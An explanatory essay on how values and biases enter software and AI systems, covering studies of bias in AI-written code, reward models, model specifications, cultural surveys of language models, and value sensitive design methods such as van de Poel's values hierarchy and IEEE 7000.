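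The models did not all favour the same race, which suggests that they had not simply absorbed one widespread prejudice. Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses each word, also made a large difference. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 raised CodeLlama's share of biased programs from 28.5% to 65.2% but cut Codechat-bison's from 40.1% to 19.4%. A programmer who lowers the temperature to get more predictable code may therefore change how the program treats people without knowing it.

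Telling a model to be fair was no more dependable than reminding an engineer. A separate check worked better. Rabbi and colleagues added a step that uses the task description to list the only details the program may use, before any code is written. Another step compares the finished code with the list and rewrites it if necessary. With GPT-3.5, this produced 65% less bias than a single model working alone. If the list leaves out something the program needs, such as age in a rule about pensions, somebody will probably notice the visibly wrong answers, whereas an unnecessary rule about religion can go unnoticed for years.

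Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reduces bias in code, using nine openly available models and tasks about hiring, college admission and medical treatment. They counted a program as biased if it added or subtracted points for a personal detail such as race. Reasoning reduced the share of biased programs from 64% to 40% on average.

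Part of this improvement may reflect broken code rather than less bias, because this method would count a program as unbiased if it was too broken to score anyone. The models with the largest reductions also tended to write much worse code when they reasoned. For Llama 2 13B, the share of biased programs fell from 80% to 18%, but an automatic score for code quality fell from 0.80 to 0.27. Qwen3-14B wrote better code when it reasoned, and its share of biased programs fell only from 71% to 59%.

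Some models wrote sensible reasoning and then produced code that didn't follow it. One model, asked to evaluate applicants for a course for computer teachers, wrote that it should be "cautious about bias", then gave an extra point to anyone who was male or whose race was recorded as "minority" or "underrepresented". The rule may have been an attempt to help disadvantaged applicants. But if the database recorded race as "Black" or "Asian", as the test did, the part about race would never apply, and only men would get the point.

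The largest model Sun and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is small compared with the leading commercial systems. Systematic tests of widely used models such as ChatGPT and Gemini are rare, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026). The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better on these tasks, but a company that uses one to write hiring software can check the program for bias by changing the personal details and running it again.

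AI models also favor some companies' products. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that across seven models, more than 30% of the programs that needed cloud hosting used Amazon's services and only 2% used Microsoft's. The companies' market shares do not explain a gap this large, so it may come partly from how developers collected the data or trained the models. Such a bias can affect thousands of projects even if nobody intended it. A programmer who accepts the suggestion has in effect chosen a supplier, and switching later can be expensive.

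### Can another model find the bias?

If AI models write biased code, perhaps they can also review it. Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code*, started from an existing collection of 7,840 short Python functions that AI models had written for tasks chosen to bring out bias. Two of the researchers labelled 784 of them by hand, and a function could have several labels:

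| Type of bias | Example or meaning | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | A function called "find_superficial_people" that selects by ethnicity | 784 |
| Stereotype | Linking a trait to a group | 439 |
| Demographic | Better or worse treatment for a group | 407 |
| Representational | Leaving other groups out of something desirable | 113 |
| Threshold | A rigid cutoff, such as an age limit | 113 |
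| Proxy | A neutral-looking detail that stands in for a group | 5 |

Because of how the collection was made, these numbers do not measure how common each type is in ordinary code. A function with a name like "find_superficial_people" may also be harmless to the people in the database if it never runs.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97% of the stereotypes and 96% of the demographic biases, but 22% of its stereotype labels and 28% of its demographic labels were wrong. Its perfect score for naming bias means little, because every function had that label and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored the same. Basha and colleagues had refined their instructions to Gemini on 600 of the same 784 functions, so its scores on new code might be lower.

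The model identified only one of the five proxies and wrongly applied the label more than 30 times. Five cases are too few to measure its accuracy precisely. Proxies are hard to identify because they depend on context that a short function doesn't show. For example, whether a person's occupation stands in for their social class depends on the place and the purpose.

Basha and colleagues recommend that a person make the final judgement, but that person may be in a hurry. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 developers work for an hour each and recorded 2,013 actions. They judged that 48.8% of the actions involved a cognitive bias, a habit of thought that leads people away from sound reasoning, such as taking the quickest result. These biases were more common when the developers were using an AI tool. Although they are not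 prejudices against people, a developer who accepts the first program that runs will also accept any prejudice in it.

The swapping test would not catch a proxy either. Suppose a hiring program deducts points for every year out of work. Changing an applicant from female to male does not change the score, so the program passes. It may still reject many mothers who took time off to raise children, and somebody has to check which applicants have gaps in employment to find that out.

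## How do values get into systems that learn from data?

A driver who distrusted the ticketing program could, in principle, read its code and find the ten-second cutoff. A system that learns from data may have no such line of code. People choose examples for it to learn from and a measure of success, and a training process adjusts the numbers inside the system until it scores well. People keep making choices until the system is released, but the effects of their choices are spread across millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

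Suppose a newspaper wants software to hide abusive comments under its articles, and later adds a chatbot that answers readers' questions.

### The objective

The objective is the number that training is meant to raise or lower. For the comment software, an engineer might choose accuracy, the share of comments it classifies correctly. If 50 of every 1,000 comments are abusive, a program that hides nothing is 95% accurate. The editors might object that missing a threat is 20 times as bad as hiding a joke. But if the engineer counts each missed abusive comment as 20 mistakes, hiding nothing adds up to 1,000 mistakes and hiding everything to only 950, so a program that can't tell abusive comments from harmless ones will hide them all.

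The engineer usually makes this choice. As with the threshold for medical scans, the engineer may keep a default without meaning to treat the two mistakes as equal. The editors may never hear about the choice.

Researchers' habits influence which objectives seem normal. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They read more than 3,500 sentences and noted every quality a paper treated as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working on new data) in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. About 68% mentioned no need in society, and 98% mentioned no possible harm.

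Birhane and colleagues argue that the papers define their most common values in ways that help to centralise power. The counts alone can't establish this, because they show what authors wrote to persuade reviewers, and a paper on a general mathematical method may have no obvious user to discuss. The share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% to 55% over the decade, but companies could have hired people who already held these values.

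The papers are also old. In 2020 one of the two conferences, NeurIPS, began requiring authors to discuss the good and bad effects their work might have on society. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of these statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and found that some listed only benefits. Most submissions had a statement of about 100 words, and most of the 50 researchers in a separate survey had spent less than two hours on theirs. Such a short statement, written after the work is finished, is unlikely to change the work's objective.

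A later study covered far more papers in less depth. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used word lists to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. Mentions of seven of these values increased in AI-related fields. Computer vision abstracts still stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Birhane and colleagues had warned that automatic methods favour values that are easy to spot, so a word list may miss concern for justice when an author expresses it in unusual words.

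### The data

The newspaper already has years of comments, so its engineer will probably use those. But abuse, the problem the software is supposed to solve, drove some readers away long ago. They left few comments, so the program will learn little about how they write, even though nobody intended to leave them out.

Developers of language models collect text on a much larger scale, and much of it is in English. They decide which sources to include, but the opinions in those sources come from millions of people who weren't writing to train a chatbot.

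Developers can also choose data to give a model particular values, though this may not work. AceGPT-7B is a small model that its developers trained further on Arabic text to suit Arabic speakers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave it a survey about values. It would not answer one question, and when they filled the gap with a middling answer, the result was closest to those of countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They offer this only as an illustration, and they asked the questions in English, so the result might have been different in Arabic.

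### The labels

The comment software's examples have to be labelled as abusive or not, usually by annotators following instructions from the newspaper or a contractor. Annotators told to mark insults will pass a politely worded comment saying that immigrants should go home. If they are told to mark anything that would make a reader leave the discussion, they may mark that comment, depending on which reader they imagine.

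Annotators with the same instructions also disagree, partly because of who they are and what they believe. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues ran two online studies in which people of varied backgrounds and politics rated how toxic social media posts were. Conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely than others to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. If a newspaper trained its comment filter on ratings from many such annotators, the filter could hide harmless comments by Black readers without the editors intending it.

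Careful preparation doesn't remove all disagreement. The team that studied the 100 machine learning papers worked on them for more than a year and discussed difficult sentences together. Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time about whether a sentence expressed a given value. They were checking for 75 values, most of which any one sentence will lack, so two people would often agree just by marking most values absent. Their agreement on which values each paper contained was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

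Training data normally keeps one answer for each example. Jiang and colleagues had two annotators discuss each sentence until they settled on a single label. Other researchers take a majority vote, so if three of five annotators call a comment abusive, the software learns that it is abusive, just as it would if all five had agreed.

Values sometimes enter a system through the list of labels used to sort its data. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images that helped start the AI boom in 2012, took its categories from WordNet, an existing database of English words. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), an anthropological review, recounts what the scholar Kate Crawford found among ImageNet's 2,833 subcategories for "person". A photograph of a woman smiling in a bikini was labelled "slattern, slut, slovenly woman, trollop", and one of a young man drinking beer was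 labelled "alcoholic, boozer, soaker, souse".

A database of English needs these words because people use them, but using one to describe a stranger in a photograph may be indefensible. Whoever reused the list to label pictures turned its words into descriptions of people, probably without reading all 2,833 entries.

### Ratings of answers

A chatbot usually needs another kind of training after its language model has learned to predict text. Raters compare pairs of the model's answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second system, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn high rewards.

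Many reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assigns each answer a number, the reward *r*, and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. Dividing P(A) by P(B) leaves e^(r_A − r_B), so

r_A − r_B = ln(P(A) / P(B)).

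Training sets the rewards to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Suppose readers ask the newspaper's chatbot whether the city should ban cars from its centre. Answer A recommends a policy, while answer B only sets out the arguments. If 70% of raters always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, A's reward will be higher than B's by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. A chatbot that maximises reward will then give everyone A, including the readers who wanted B.

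The lead would also be 0.85 if every rater were unsure and picked A 70% of the time. Once the choices are pooled, the model has no data to distinguish a divided public from a hesitant one. A chatbot that only maximises reward would give everyone A however small the majority, even with a split of 51 to 49, where A's lead would be just 0.04.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to the model they started with. If that model gave A and B equally often, the trained chatbot's odds of giving A are (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The chatbot gives A 70% of the time with a strong penalty (β = 1) and 99.98% of the time with a weak one (β = 0.1).

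With a strong penalty, the system still gives answer B, but at random. A reader who wants A gets it 70% of the time, and a reader who wants B gets it 30% of the time, so the share of satisfied readers is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Giving everyone A would satisfy the 70% who want it. To do better, the newspaper has to find out who wants which answer, for example by letting readers choose.

Overruling a minority is right when the minority is mistaken. If 30% of raters think Sydney is the capital of Australia, the chatbot should still tell everyone it is Canberra. But the model gives the majority's answer the same lead of 0.85 whether the other raters got a fact wrong or reasonably disagree about a policy. It also doesn't account for how strongly raters feel, so 70 people with a slight preference for an answer outweigh 30 who find that answer offensive.

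Each rater intends only to pick the better answer. The company decides whom to hire, what to tell them and how to combine their choices. If it had recruited the same two groups in the opposite proportions, every reader would get B, even though no rater's opinion had changed.

### The model specification

A developer can also write down the values it wants in a model specification, which describes how its model should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. The company deliberately chooses which values to include, sometimes after asking the public.

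On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The programmer of the ticketing software had to choose a default for unforeseen cases, but OpenAI hopes that a model which has learned the reasons behind its instructions can work out what to do.

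The update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the outer limits. Businesses that build on its models direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If the newspaper used an OpenAI model, it could restrict the chatbot to local news and a reader could ask for shorter answers, but neither could lift a limit OpenAI had set.

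Values this broad will sometimes conflict. Suppose a reader has decided to stop taking a prescribed drug and asks the chatbot how to do it. Human agency is a reason to explain, and harm minimisation is a reason to send the reader to a doctor. A sensible answer can do both, but this becomes harder if the reader replies that the doctor has refused to help and that they will stop tonight anyway.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a human reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If he is right, the people who write the training examples and rate the answers will decide the difficult cases, and the public spec won't show what they decided.

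Writing a value down is not enough to put it into the model. In van de Poel and Kroes's terms, a specification states what the designers intend, but the model embodies the value only if it also behaves accordingly. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect its new Model Spec and that it was exploring new ways to train them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

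OpenAI had begun to measure the gap after an earlier update. It tested models with prompts that AI had generated and experts had reviewed, and ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. Early results showed improvement, but OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the model and judged how well the model followed them, so tests by outsiders would be more convincing.

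Outsiders can run such tests only because the Spec is public. OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing it in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), saying it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". A reader who finds the chatbot preachy can cite the Spec's passage on human agency in a complaint. No public document records the raters' 70%, so a reader who dislikes answer A has no such passage to cite.

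### Filters at release

Before releasing a model, a developer may add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers. Businesses that use the model can add more. The newspaper's lawyers, worried about what the chatbot might say, could ask for a filter that blocks every message containing the word "suicide". It would also block a reader looking for a helpline number, which the lawyers probably don't intend. That reader would see only a refusal and couldn't tell whether the newspaper or the developer was responsible.

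Developers also train models to refuse certain questions without a separate filter. Nguyen and Ahmad asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are, and it declined to answer in all 30 wordings they tried. AceGPT-7B would not answer the question about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute these refusals to safety training, which often treats such topics as sensitive.

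A refusal may not be as neutral as it looks. The earlier Model Spec, quoted by Maginative, stated that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". This seems right when a reader wants to understand the debate about abortion and learns nothing. It applies less well to Llama's refusals, because declining to give an opinion is different from declining to discuss the subject. The survey required a number from 1 to 10, so the model could not explain both sides without taking one.

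### Where the finished models stand

Researchers often look for a model's values by giving it a survey written for people. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024 ten questions from international surveys. They used the answers to place the models on a map with 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

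All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Tao and colleagues could not tell why, but they mention the English wording of the questions, the mix of training text and the values of the American development team as possible causes.

The answers may not reflect the models' own values, because the instructions told each model to answer as "an average human being". The average human being does not think like a Finn, so the answers may instead be a poor estimate of what people in general think, which would be a factual mistake.

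Models' answers can come much closer to a country's values when the prompt names the country. When told to answer as a person from Jordan, GPT-4o came within 0.36 units of the Jordanian position, but the same instruction for Finland moved it from 0.20 units away to 2.43. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used a map with a different scale to test how well four newer models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) could portray 40 countries. When the question mentioned no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey results. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24.

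These portraits were somewhat out of date: on average, they best matched surveys from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of the change. A model can thus preserve values that a society has since abandoned, even if its developers wanted an accurate picture.

Still, the models clearly contain a lot of information about what people in other countries think, so more information about Jordan would not necessarily change how a model answers someone who mentions no country. Training has fixed this default, and a Jordanian user has to know about it to ask for something else.

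### How far to trust the surveys

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test by Tao and colleagues on 12 models, most of them small or a few years old, from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to appear on the map. All ten, including the four Chinese ones, were on the self-expression side, the same general lean Tao and colleagues had found.

The models' exact positions changed with the wording of the prompt. Switching the instructions from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one moved one model by 2.4 units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how justifiable homosexuality is, 25 of 29 rewordings changed the rating.

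To see how often this mattered, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated, σ_prompt is how much they vary between wordings, and σ_culture is how much average answers vary between models. The ratio was above 1, meaning the noise was larger than the differences between models, in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

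If all the models give nearly the same answer, σ_culture is tiny, so even slight variation in a model's answers can produce a high ratio and fail the test. A high ratio is therefore a good reason not to claim that one model is more Finnish than another, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models lean the same way.

### Do models share their makers' politics?

People seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a survey. To get closer to ordinary use, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the model that wrote it, in a new conversation, and asked how favourable the description was.

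Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The sharpest contrast was between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

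The title overstates what the study can show. Buyl and colleagues knew where each company was based but did not ask its staff about their politics. The American and Chinese models also answered in different languages, and language alone can affect a model's answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. The shifts varied across 14 topics, and no language leaned consistently in one direction.

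Another experiment suggests that such leanings can enter during the later training that turns a text-predicting model into a chatbot. Researchers tested models from seven developers before and after this training, making them take sides in scenarios involving 28 pairs of countries. For six of the seven developers, the later training moved the answers towards the developer's own country or region.

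Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, shifted the most. The first version did not clearly lean for or against China, while the chatbot favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Mistral, a French model, favoured France only when the researchers asked in French.

A model's attitudes to countries therefore seem to depend more on the choices made after it has learned to predict text than on the internet text it learned from. These choices include the examples of good answers, the ratings and any written rules. A company might have set out to make its model patriotic, but it could get the same result by accident if it hired all its raters in one country.

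### From answers to actions

People's answers to values surveys correlate with their behaviour to some extent, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of language models. One of the ten survey questions is about signing petitions, and it is unclear what a chatbot's answer would predict. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) notes that models may also answer differently when forced to choose from a list than when they can write freely. In the tests of AI-written code, one model wrote that it should be cautious about bias and then gave men an extra point.

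In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) looked at a model's writing instead. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce 600 metaphors for time, death, success, family and freedom. Some prompts named the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, and others named no country. A second program measured how similar the metaphors were in meaning.

If the model had an American default, the metaphors it wrote for no country in particular should have been closer to the American ones than to the others. That was true in six of 20 comparisons, mostly for time and death. In two, they were closer to another country's metaphors, and in the remaining 12 there was no significant difference. This American lean is much less consistent than the survey results would suggest, although the evidence comes from one small study of one model.

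Naming a country did not always produce richer writing either. Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 used the same image, a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside it into the sky. The image comes from a real philosophical tradition, but an Indian novelist who asked for ideas would have received little variety.

Some researchers now build tests around situations. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to turn ten survey items into scenarios, so that a model has to respond to a case instead of rating a statement. The newspaper could run a simpler test, and its editors would learn more from it than from the chatbot's distance from Finland. They could give the chatbot a few hundred questions that readers have actually asked, in the languages those readers speak at home, and have some of the readers mark the answers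 that failed them.

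## How can a team turn a stated value into a design requirement?

A newspaper's editors may want a chatbot that is fair to every reader, but nobody can test for that value until the editors decide what a fair chatbot does. Engineers work from requirements, which are testable statements of what a system must do. For example, the editors could require the chatbot to answer in the language of the question, although it could meet that requirement and still be unfair in many other ways.

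In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide value sensitive design, their method for working with values, into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the conceptual part, designers work out whom the system will affect and what the values at stake mean. In the empirical part, they study those people through interviews, surveys or experiments. In the technical part, they examine existing technology or build something new. They go back and forth between the three because what they learn in one often changes another.

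### Informed consent for cookies

One of the method's original cases was about cookies, the small files that websites store on people's computers, often to recognise returning visitors. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of websites that collected personal information neither told visitors they were doing so nor asked for their consent. In a poll from the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

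The researchers began by defining informed consent, using the rules for experiments on people to arrive at five criteria. Users must be given accurate information about the likely benefits and harms, understand it, be mentally capable of consenting, be free from pressure, and have a clear chance to refuse or to change their minds later.

*Cookies and web browser design*, a 2001 paper, used these criteria to review how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had handled cookies over five years, starting in 1995. The browsers had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more ways to refuse them. But in 1999 both still accepted every cookie unless the user changed the settings, and neither explained what harm a cookie might do. Internet Explorer users had to decline cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, one at a time.

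The researchers then altered the Mozilla browser so that an entry appeared in a sidebar whenever a site set a cookie. The entry was red for third-party cookies and green for all others. Users could click on the entry to find out more or to manage the cookie.

After evaluating early versions, the researchers added a sixth criterion to their definition, minimal distraction. A browser that interrupts people about every trivial cookie trains them to click without reading, much as people now press "accept all" to get rid of a cookie banner. They may then pay no attention when an important cookie comes along.

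Friedman and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, which seems right. They turned a value into a working feature, but we can't tell from a sidebar in one modified browser whether the method produces better software than careful designers would have written without it.

### People who never touch the system

Another of the method's early cases shows how a team identifies stakeholders. Researchers put a large screen in an office to show a live view of the plaza outside. The office worker was a direct stakeholder, and the people crossing the plaza, who appeared on the screen without knowing it, were indirect stakeholders. The researchers surveyed 750 of the people in the plaza and interviewed 30. More women than men were worried about their privacy, whether the picture went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. The tests on office workers, which measured things like heart rate, would not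 have shown this on their own.

After listing the stakeholders, the team writes down how each group might gain or lose and matches these effects to values. Almost anyone can count as an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. This is sensible, but the team has to guess who is strongly affected before it has spoken to them.

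Interviews can make a value specific enough to turn into a requirement. Friedman and colleagues imagine an older person considering a home camera system who doesn't mind relatives knowing that somebody has visited, but doesn't want them to know who. When the interviewer asks why, the person says there might be a new friend, who is none of the family's business. A designer could turn that answer into a requirement that the system report visits without identifying the visitor.

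### From equity to a form that people can finish

Value sensitive design has no concrete procedure for turning values into requirements, as Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026) point out in *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*. Van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy in 2013 to fill this gap. Under this method, designers first translate a value into norms, which describe what respecting that value means in a particular setting, and then translate the norms into requirements.

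*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), from the Delft Design for Values Institute, recounts Van de Poel's example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that a hen should have enough living space, and the requirements include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. An inspector can check this with a tape measure. But that area is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, so a farmer can meet the requirement exactly and a reasonable person could still doubt that the housing serves animal welfare.

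Now suppose a council is designing an online form for a benefit and has chosen equity as a value. The team settles on the norm that the form itself should turn away no eligible group. To find requirements, the designers can go through the form and ask who would get stuck at each point:

| Who gets stuck | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Someone staying on friends' sofas, at the compulsory address field | The form accepts a claim from a person with no fixed address |
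| A blind applicant, at a calendar that works only with a mouse | A person using only a keyboard and a screen reader can complete every page |
| Someone whose employer takes two weeks to send a payslip | An applicant can save an unfinished claim and return to it for 30 days |
| Someone without a passport, at the online identity check | The form offers another way to prove identity and keeps the original date of claim |

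A tester can try each of these and record a pass or a fail. The form could pass all four and still turn away a group that the designers never thought of.

Designers can also work upwards, starting from a feature and asking what it is for. Suppose the old form logs people out after ten minutes and deletes their answers. The security staff explain that many applicants use library computers, and without the logout the next person could read their claims. So the feature protects privacy, but it disadvantages anyone who reads slowly.

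*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes several ways to handle such a conflict. The team could score both values on one scale and look for the best total, or set a minimum for each, perhaps by allowing 20 minutes. It could look for another adequate way to specify one of the values. Or it could find a new design that avoids the conflict, such as a form that locks after ten minutes but saves the answers behind a password. Here the new design is clearly better than a compromise on the number of minutes.

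The hierarchy is less help in deciding whether to build the thing at all. After van de Poel's lecture on the hens, a listener asked whether somebody who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters but said his approach doesn't cover it. The council may face a similar question if it already knows from other records who is eligible. It could then pay them without any form, but a team whose hierarchy begins with a form is unlikely to suggest this.

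### Two teams, one value

The steps of the hierarchy are not deductions. *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, a 2020 paper that uses the hierarchy, treats this as an advantage because people can see each step and argue about it. The lack of deduction also means two competent teams can start with the same value and end up with different requirements.

Suppose two teams both want the form to work for people who speak little English, and both require a gap of no more than ten percentage points between language groups. They disagree about what to count:

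| | English speakers | Speakers of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 1,000 | 200 |
| Start the form | 800 | 100 |
| Finish the form | 720 | 85 |
| Finish, as a share of those who start | 90% | 85% |
| Finish, as a share of all eligible people | 72% | 42.5% |

The form passes if a team counts only the people who start it, because the gap is five points, but fails if the team counts everyone eligible, because the gap is then nearly 30 points.

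Both teams have a reasonable argument. Designers control what happens on the form, and some eligible people may never have heard of the benefit. But if people don't apply because a neighbour told them the form is only in English, its design has excluded them even though they never opened it. The council can't use the hierarchy to decide between these readings, but it can use it to see that the teams agree about equity and disagree about what "the form itself" covers. Another discussion of how much everyone values equity would therefore be pointless.

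To fill in the table, the council also has to find out what languages applicants speak, which raises the issue of privacy. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy. All three are reasonable, but each leads to a different database. If privacy means secrecy, the council should collect as little as possible and leave out the language question. If it means control over one's own information, the council can ask, as long as applicants may decline to answer and can withdraw their answers later. If it means that information should go only where people would find it appropriate, the council can ask but must keep the answers from the staff who investigate fraud.

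*Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) proposes using formal logic to link values to requirements, but notes that turning values into requirements takes significant expertise and "may produce diverse results". A team still has to choose the requirements before it can use logic to check whether a system meets them.

### What the IEEE 7000 standard adds

In 2021 the IEEE, an international association of engineers, published IEEE 7000, a standard process for addressing ethical concerns during design. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Organisations can apply it through value-based engineering, which condenses the standard into three stages.

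A team first describes how the proposed system would work, whom it would affect and how much control the organisation would have over its partners. For the benefits form, that should include the company that checks identities. If the company rejects everyone without a passport, the form will turn those people away, however well the council's programmers do their work.

Next, the team looks for values from several ethical perspectives. Utilitarianism considers harms and benefits, such as the hours applicants lose. Virtue ethics considers character, such as whether questions that imply suspicion teach people to hide things. Duty ethics considers obligations, and the team also takes the local culture into account. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) tested this kind of exercise and concluded that different theories encourage different perspectives on a technology,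 which is a reason to use more than one. The team then groups the effects it found under values and ranks them.

The approach goes beyond asking users what they need because, according to *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, a 2020 paper, many end users don't recognise privacy or transparency as a need. An applicant in a hurry for money may well say that the form only has to be quick.

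In the last stage, the team turns the ranked values into "ethical value requirements". Some are technical and others are organisational, such as having staff available to take claims by telephone. A risk analysis then produces detailed system requirements, with a fuller impact assessment if the system is high-risk.

Throughout the process, the organisation has to manage its relations with stakeholders and keep its decisions open to inspection. Under value-based engineering, it publishes an ethical policy statement and keeps a register of values, so that a reader can trace a requirement to the value behind it. Senior managers have to endorse the values personally and be willing to abandon a system if they can't solve its ethical problems.

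A council that follows all this has shown that it consulted people, ranked values and kept records, but not that it ranked the values well or that everyone can finish the form. The two teams that disagreed about language groups could both conform to the standard. Austrian Standards also offers a certificate in value-based engineering, but it certifies a person's competence and doesn't guarantee any product that person works on.

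Vienna announced in October 2024 that it would use the process to improve its online portal, mein.wien, and that it aimed to obtain at least one certification. A training provider has used the process to assess new business software, and a research project has applied it to cultured meat.

It is easier to find examples of teams using frameworks for building values into design than evidence that these frameworks improve results. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, counted more than 18 such frameworks and proposed a way to evaluate them. Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues (2021) complained in *Investigating the potential impact of values on requirements and software engineering* that the field had not moved beyond case studies of single applications.

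Sutcliffe and colleagues studied the apps that Britain's National Health Service released to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. The first version, released in May 2020, sent users' details and contacts to a central database. About 20% of people downloaded it, against a target of 60%. The second version, released that September, kept contact data off the central system, and about 35% downloaded it, according to early reports. They scored the features of both versions against a list of values and found that the second did better, mainly on security and privacy.

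This fits the download figures, but Sutcliffe and colleagues did the scoring afterwards and based one of the scores partly on those poor figures. They also concluded that values alone couldn't explain how many people used the apps. The first app had trouble detecting nearby phones, and poor publicity and distrust of the government may also have put people off. So even if a team chooses the right value and specifies it well, few people may install the software.

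### When the requirement passes and the value fails

San Francisco's school district scored almost perfectly on one measure of equity but still fell short of achieving equity. Its algorithm for assigning pupils gave priority to children from the areas whose schools had the lowest test scores. In van de Poel's terms, the value was equity, the norm was that these children should be able to get into popular schools, and the requirement was the priority rule. According to Robertson and colleagues, 96% of children with priority got their first choice in 2017, compared with 58% of other applicants.

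But at the schools these children attended, an average of only 45.0% of third-grade pupils met the state's standard in English, compared with 57.2% at the schools other children attended. The priority rule probably did some good, since the schools in the children's own neighbourhoods averaged 31.6%. But the rule could not help a family reach a school on the far side of the city. One parent without a car, whose child had special needs, recalled a counsellor recommending a school three blocks uphill.

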